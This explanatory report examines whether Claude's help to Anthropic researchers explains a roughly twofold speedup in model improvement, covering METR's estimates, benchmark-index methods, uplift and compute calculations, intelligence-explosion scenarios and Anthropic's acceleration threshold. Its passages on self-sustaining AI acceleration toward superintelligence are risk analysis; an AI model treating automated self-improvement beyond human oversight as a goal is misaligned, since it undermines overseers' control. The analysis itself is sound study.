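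Evaluators are also trying to test the less structured parts of research. For Mythos 5.1, METR used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Two tests by Epoch AI suggest that public models still fall short on such work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train models like Claude, so its work is only partly comparable to Anthropic's. But Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in Anthropic's three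 tests, so the use of older models can't explain the poor result.

This is probably because a score lets an agent benefit from many quick attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, fifty independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one correct solution, which a computer can pick out if it can recognise correct solutions. If nobody can tell which attempts are correct, choosing one at random still gives only a 10% chance. Claude's best test results should therefore predict its performance well on jobs such as speeding up a training script, but much less well on choosing a research programme, where it may take months to find out whether even one attempt succeeded.

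## Whether faster researchers explain faster model improvement

If Claude helps Anthropic's researchers as much as the polls, code records and tests suggest, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. METR estimated from the models' benchmark scores that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Linking the change to Claude is harder, because a company can also speed up by buying chips, hiring people or finding a better training method.

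### How AECI measures the pace

No single benchmark can track several years of progress. Early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of it, and at both ends the scores barely distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index to get around this by combining many benchmarks. A statistical procedure gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and picks the values that best reproduce the actual scores. In the basic version of this method,

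expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models from 2024 and 2026 can have a place on the same scale even if they share no useful test, as long as the models in between link them.

AECI is Anthropic's version of the index, and it also covers models the company hasn't released. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, this is roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

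The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, most of which fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out that the pace barely changed.

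Part of the trouble is that a handful of questions can have a large effect on the newest AECI scores, which determine how steep the recent trend is. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models get nearly everything right, and in the formula above, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%.

### A lasting change or a single jump

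Suppose a company's models had been gaining 10 points a year, and then one unusually good model added an extra 9. That year's gain would be 19 points, or 1.9 times the old pace, even if the models gained only 10 points the next year.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could explain Mythos this way. The unreleased models make that explanation less convincing, because scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Brinsa reports that they also made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off. But Anthropic finished training these models between July and October 2026, so they add only a few months of evidence.

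The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If its models gained 10 points a year then but 13 in a more typical period, a recent pace of 19 would be about 1.5 times the typical pace.

METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' scores would distort the estimate of Anthropic's trend.

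Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could also explain some of the rise. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI capabilities have accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, including its own index. The data fitted best when Epoch gave reasoning models a separate trend, in which they jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although several other curves fitted nearly as well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's earlier period. The slower months before that release lower the earlier period's pace, so part of the 1.9 may come from a change that had already happened by October 2025.

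METR weighed the benchmark estimates together with the redacted evidence. Most of the team estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speedup

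Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, which are improvements in training methods that get more capability out of the same computation. If training compute grows by the same percentage every year, it adds the same amount of progress every year, so it can't make progress speed up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster improvement.

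Progress in methods must therefore have sped up by more than overall model progress did. Suppose methods supplied two thirds of the old progress and training compute one third. For the total to double while training compute still adds its third, methods have to supply five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the old split was half and half, they have to supply 3 times as much. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are both uncertain.

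A research team finds better methods faster if it has more people, more R&D compute or help from AI. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the faster model improvement of late 2025. The dates support this, since Anthropic's automation index put the share of research that Claude led at below 1% as late as February 2026, four months after the faster trend began. Claude could already have been helping people write code, but hiring or a better training method is a more natural explanation for why the trend began.

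METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The published evidence points in the same direction but doesn't establish the 80% figure. Staff reported far more help from Claude in October than in March, and the share of work that Claude led rose steeply in between. But Anthropic was also hiring during those months, and nothing METR could publish shows how it separated the effect of hiring from the effect of AI.

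Another difficulty is that METR's main estimate describes a single faster trend since October 2025. If Claude's help grew several-fold during 2026, the pace might be expected to have kept climbing. One possible explanation is that other causes of the faster improvement faded as AI's contribution grew. Cotra suggests another, that faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work to find and AI has to help more and more just to keep the new pace.

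Lorica reports that METR nonetheless found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. The one-year limit matters because a company may have already arranged its chip supply for the coming year without knowing where it will get enough chips for the year after.

### What extra labour can buy

Greenblatt's model of AI research gives a way to check whether the uplift and the acceleration fit together:

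progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Progress here means how fast methods improve, and labour includes work by both people and AI. Progress, labour and compute are all multiples of their earlier levels. The exponents sum to one, so doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5, because twice as many experiments then have to share the same chips.

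With R&D compute fixed, the twelvefold uplift from the October poll would multiply progress by 12^0.55, or about 3.9. Doubling progress requires 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. Kwa cites this calculation, which matches his guess.

These figures describe how methods improve. Model improvement speeds up less because training compute keeps contributing progress at the same rate as before. The last column below assumes that methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress.

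| Labour, compared with before | Progress in methods, with R&D compute fixed | Improvement in models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

By this calculation, METR's central estimate of an acceleration of 2 corresponds to an uplift of about 5, while the staff's uplift figure of 12 would put the acceleration near METR's upper figure of 3. The gap narrows a little because Claude was already of some help in 2025. If uplift was 1.5 then, a rise to 12 is an eightfold increase, and progress in methods would be 3.1 times as fast rather than 3.9.

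Cotra works through similar steps in the opposite direction and gets a higher estimate. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so labour has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods, and a speedup of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour. (Greenblatt's exponents would give 3.5 to 7.4.) Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because improvements have become harder to find. This adjustment brings the result close to the staff's own figure, but nobody has published a measurement of how much harder improvements have become to find.

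The code records suggest a lower uplift, though for an earlier period. If coding agents gave researchers an uplift of 1.6 to 3 in the second quarter of 2026, Greenblatt's formula gives 1.3 to 1.8 times the progress in methods. Under the model, AI could therefore have caused a doubling by October only if uplift kept growing quickly after June, Claude helped with much more than code, or something else was growing too.

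### The case for R&D compute

The calculations so far hold R&D compute fixed, but Anthropic had good reason to increase it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more experiments ready to run will want more chips to run them on. Ideas are of little use if they can't be tested, so AI uplift makes each additional chip more valuable.

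In the simplest version of the argument, R&D compute grows by the same factor as uplift. If both double, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, with labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and compute about 1.37. Measured by the exponents, 55% of the speedup comes from AI labour and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the argument, describes how Tadepalli then divides METR's 80% in these proportions. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

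METR excluded training compute, but that does not answer this objection, because the chips that run experiments are a separate part of the budget. METR also found that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to assign more of it to research.

Some of METR's interviews support the argument. Barlark quotes one researcher who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another who credits Claude with letting the team run many more experiments at once. A third said that code no longer holds them up, and only ideas and compute do. If people are running many more experiments, they are probably using more chips, unless the experiments have become smaller.

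The objection also changes how much uplift the acceleration implies. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if R&D compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too. In the second case, METR's estimate is easier to reconcile with the code records, but it no longer strongly supports the poll figure of 12.

How much compute Anthropic would really add depends on its price. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same, and admits that this is probably false, since the company must either buy more chips or take them away from training and from paying customers. Suppose R&D compute grows by uplift^*x*. AI's share of the speedup from labour and compute together is then

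AI's share = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45*x*)

The share is 55% when *x* = 1 and 100% when *x* = 0. It reaches 80% when *x* is about 0.31, which means a fourfold uplift would come with only 1.5 times as much R&D compute. Tadepalli calculates that a company would add so little compute only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of R&D compute. After two doublings, the next chip would cost more than six times as much as at the start. That seems steep, but not impossible when chips are scarce and paying customers also want them.

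Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. Tadepalli doubts this, because dividing compute is one of the most important decisions such a company makes, and a share of 80% would mean that Anthropic had moved less than a third of the way to the best split after a full year.

Giving labour a much larger exponent, such as 0.9, with 0.1 for compute, could also support METR's figure, but it would conflict with spending estimates. In a formula of this kind, a company gets the most from its budget by dividing it in proportion to the exponents. Anthropic would then spend nine times as much on research staff as on R&D compute, whereas in the Epoch AI estimates that Tadepalli cites, staff cost less than R&D compute.

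The main weakness of Tadepalli's explanation is that it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, without a published record of how much R&D compute the company added. Even that figure would not settle the matter, because R&D compute was presumably already growing before October 2025. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year in Greenblatt's formula. Cotra assumes that ordinary growth of this kind only makes up for improvements becoming harder to find. If so, R&D compute that tripled every year both before and after October 2025 would explain none of the acceleration. Tadepalli's explanation therefore requires R&D compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before.

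That is plausible for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic, since more revenue means more money for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

METR's 80% figure can also be consistent with Tadepalli's calculation if it is a claim about causes. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic added R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. On that assumption, Anthropic would not have needed the extra chips without AI, so one could credit AI with the whole effect, even though the effect also depended on the chips. This argument doesn't apply to any chips that Anthropic would have bought anyway.

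The right way of counting depends on the purpose. Someone explaining why progress sped up may reasonably credit AI with the compute it attracted, but anyone deciding how to slow progress needs to know what would happen without that compute. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules that restrict R&D compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with an uplift of 2 would progress 1.5 times as fast, instead of twice as fast, if it were barred from adding R&D compute.

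### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

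This supports METR's decision to look beyond training compute for the cause. It also reduces the uplift AI must have supplied. If better methods made up 80% of the old progress instead of two thirds, they would have to advance 2.25 times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. With R&D compute fixed, that requires an uplift of about 4.4 rather than 5.3.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train its models with modest compute after using a great deal of it on experiments to find out how. The second statement fits Tadepalli's argument well, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's R&D compute grew faster in 2026 than before.

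Outsiders would struggle to check Kaplan's claim about algorithms. Epoch AI calls algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of it by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch also thinks that much of this progress may come from better training data instead of new algorithms. Anthropic can check the claim more easily because it can train models with old and new methods and compare them. Whether the gains come from data or algorithms still matters for judging Claude's role, because a company can buy better data as well as have Claude produce it.

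### Faster automation and self-sustaining acceleration

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI R&D completely, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. Davidson considers them only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People in the field call this self-sustaining acceleration an intelligence explosion.

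Self-sustaining acceleration depends on a loop in which more capable models do more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable models. Suppose one improvement makes research 10% faster. If this leads to further gains of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the gains add up to about 20% and the acceleration dies out. If the further gains are 12%, then 14.4% and so on, the acceleration continues until something else limits it. Automation lets the loop run without people, but it doesn't determine whether the gains shrink or grow with each round.

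Davidson sees the clearest change in how AI capability translates into research labour. A moderate rise in benchmark scores came with a large rise in the amount of useful research AI could do.

Some economists expect compute to be a strong bottleneck, so that extra labour adds little to total research effort unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule this out, because labour sped up, compute growth did not, and progress still roughly doubled. Tadepalli's objection, published about two weeks later, weakens this inference. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so if R&D compute grew faster, Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by paying for more chips. Davidson had already considered it plausible that compute would hold research back later.

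On the link from effort to capability, Davidson points out that some recent progress came from improvements being easier to find, for example through reinforcement learning, and takes this as slight evidence for a stronger loop. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has reason to give this explanation more weight, because the faster progress must have another cause. But improvements could become harder to find again, so this is weaker evidence about the next few years than a lasting rise in what each unit of effort produces.

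Many improvements also work better in larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms would then come from larger training runs, and would stop if training compute stopped growing.

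Davidson expects this to matter little, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much between measurements. If the benefit in the invented example grows smoothly, every tenfold increase in computation makes the design about 1.3 times as useful, so a 30% increase would raise the benefit by only about 3%. But Davidson is guessing about how the companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

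Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence leaves open whether it will compound. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to assess what caused a speedup. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the acceleration threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating R&D rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

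The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speedup from AI at less than 2x, while the private version gave a central estimate just under 2x and allowed that the speedup could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI systems.

METR reviewed both versions. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader of the public report could have thought the true figure was 1.3. METR's conclusion that the mid-July models may already have crossed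 the threshold follows naturally from a figure so close to it.

By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. Cotra quotes the prospectus for its share sale, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment and the policy as meaning that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Cotra makes a stronger case about what is causing faster progress than about how fast progress is. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation for the doubling, and METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that standard. With Tadepalli's 44%, it is less clear whether the standard is met, because the policy excludes faster growth in compute, and Anthropic would have to decide how to treat chips it added because Claude had made more experiments possible.

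The pace is more open to dispute because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average that may have been slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was even 10% higher than METR's average, a pace of 1.9 times METR's baseline would be only about 1.7 times the policy's. The redacted evidence might make up the difference, and METR's range of plausible values extends well above two. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. If that includes progress in the near future, a company that thinks it may meet the threshold imminently could hardly argue that it is still far away.
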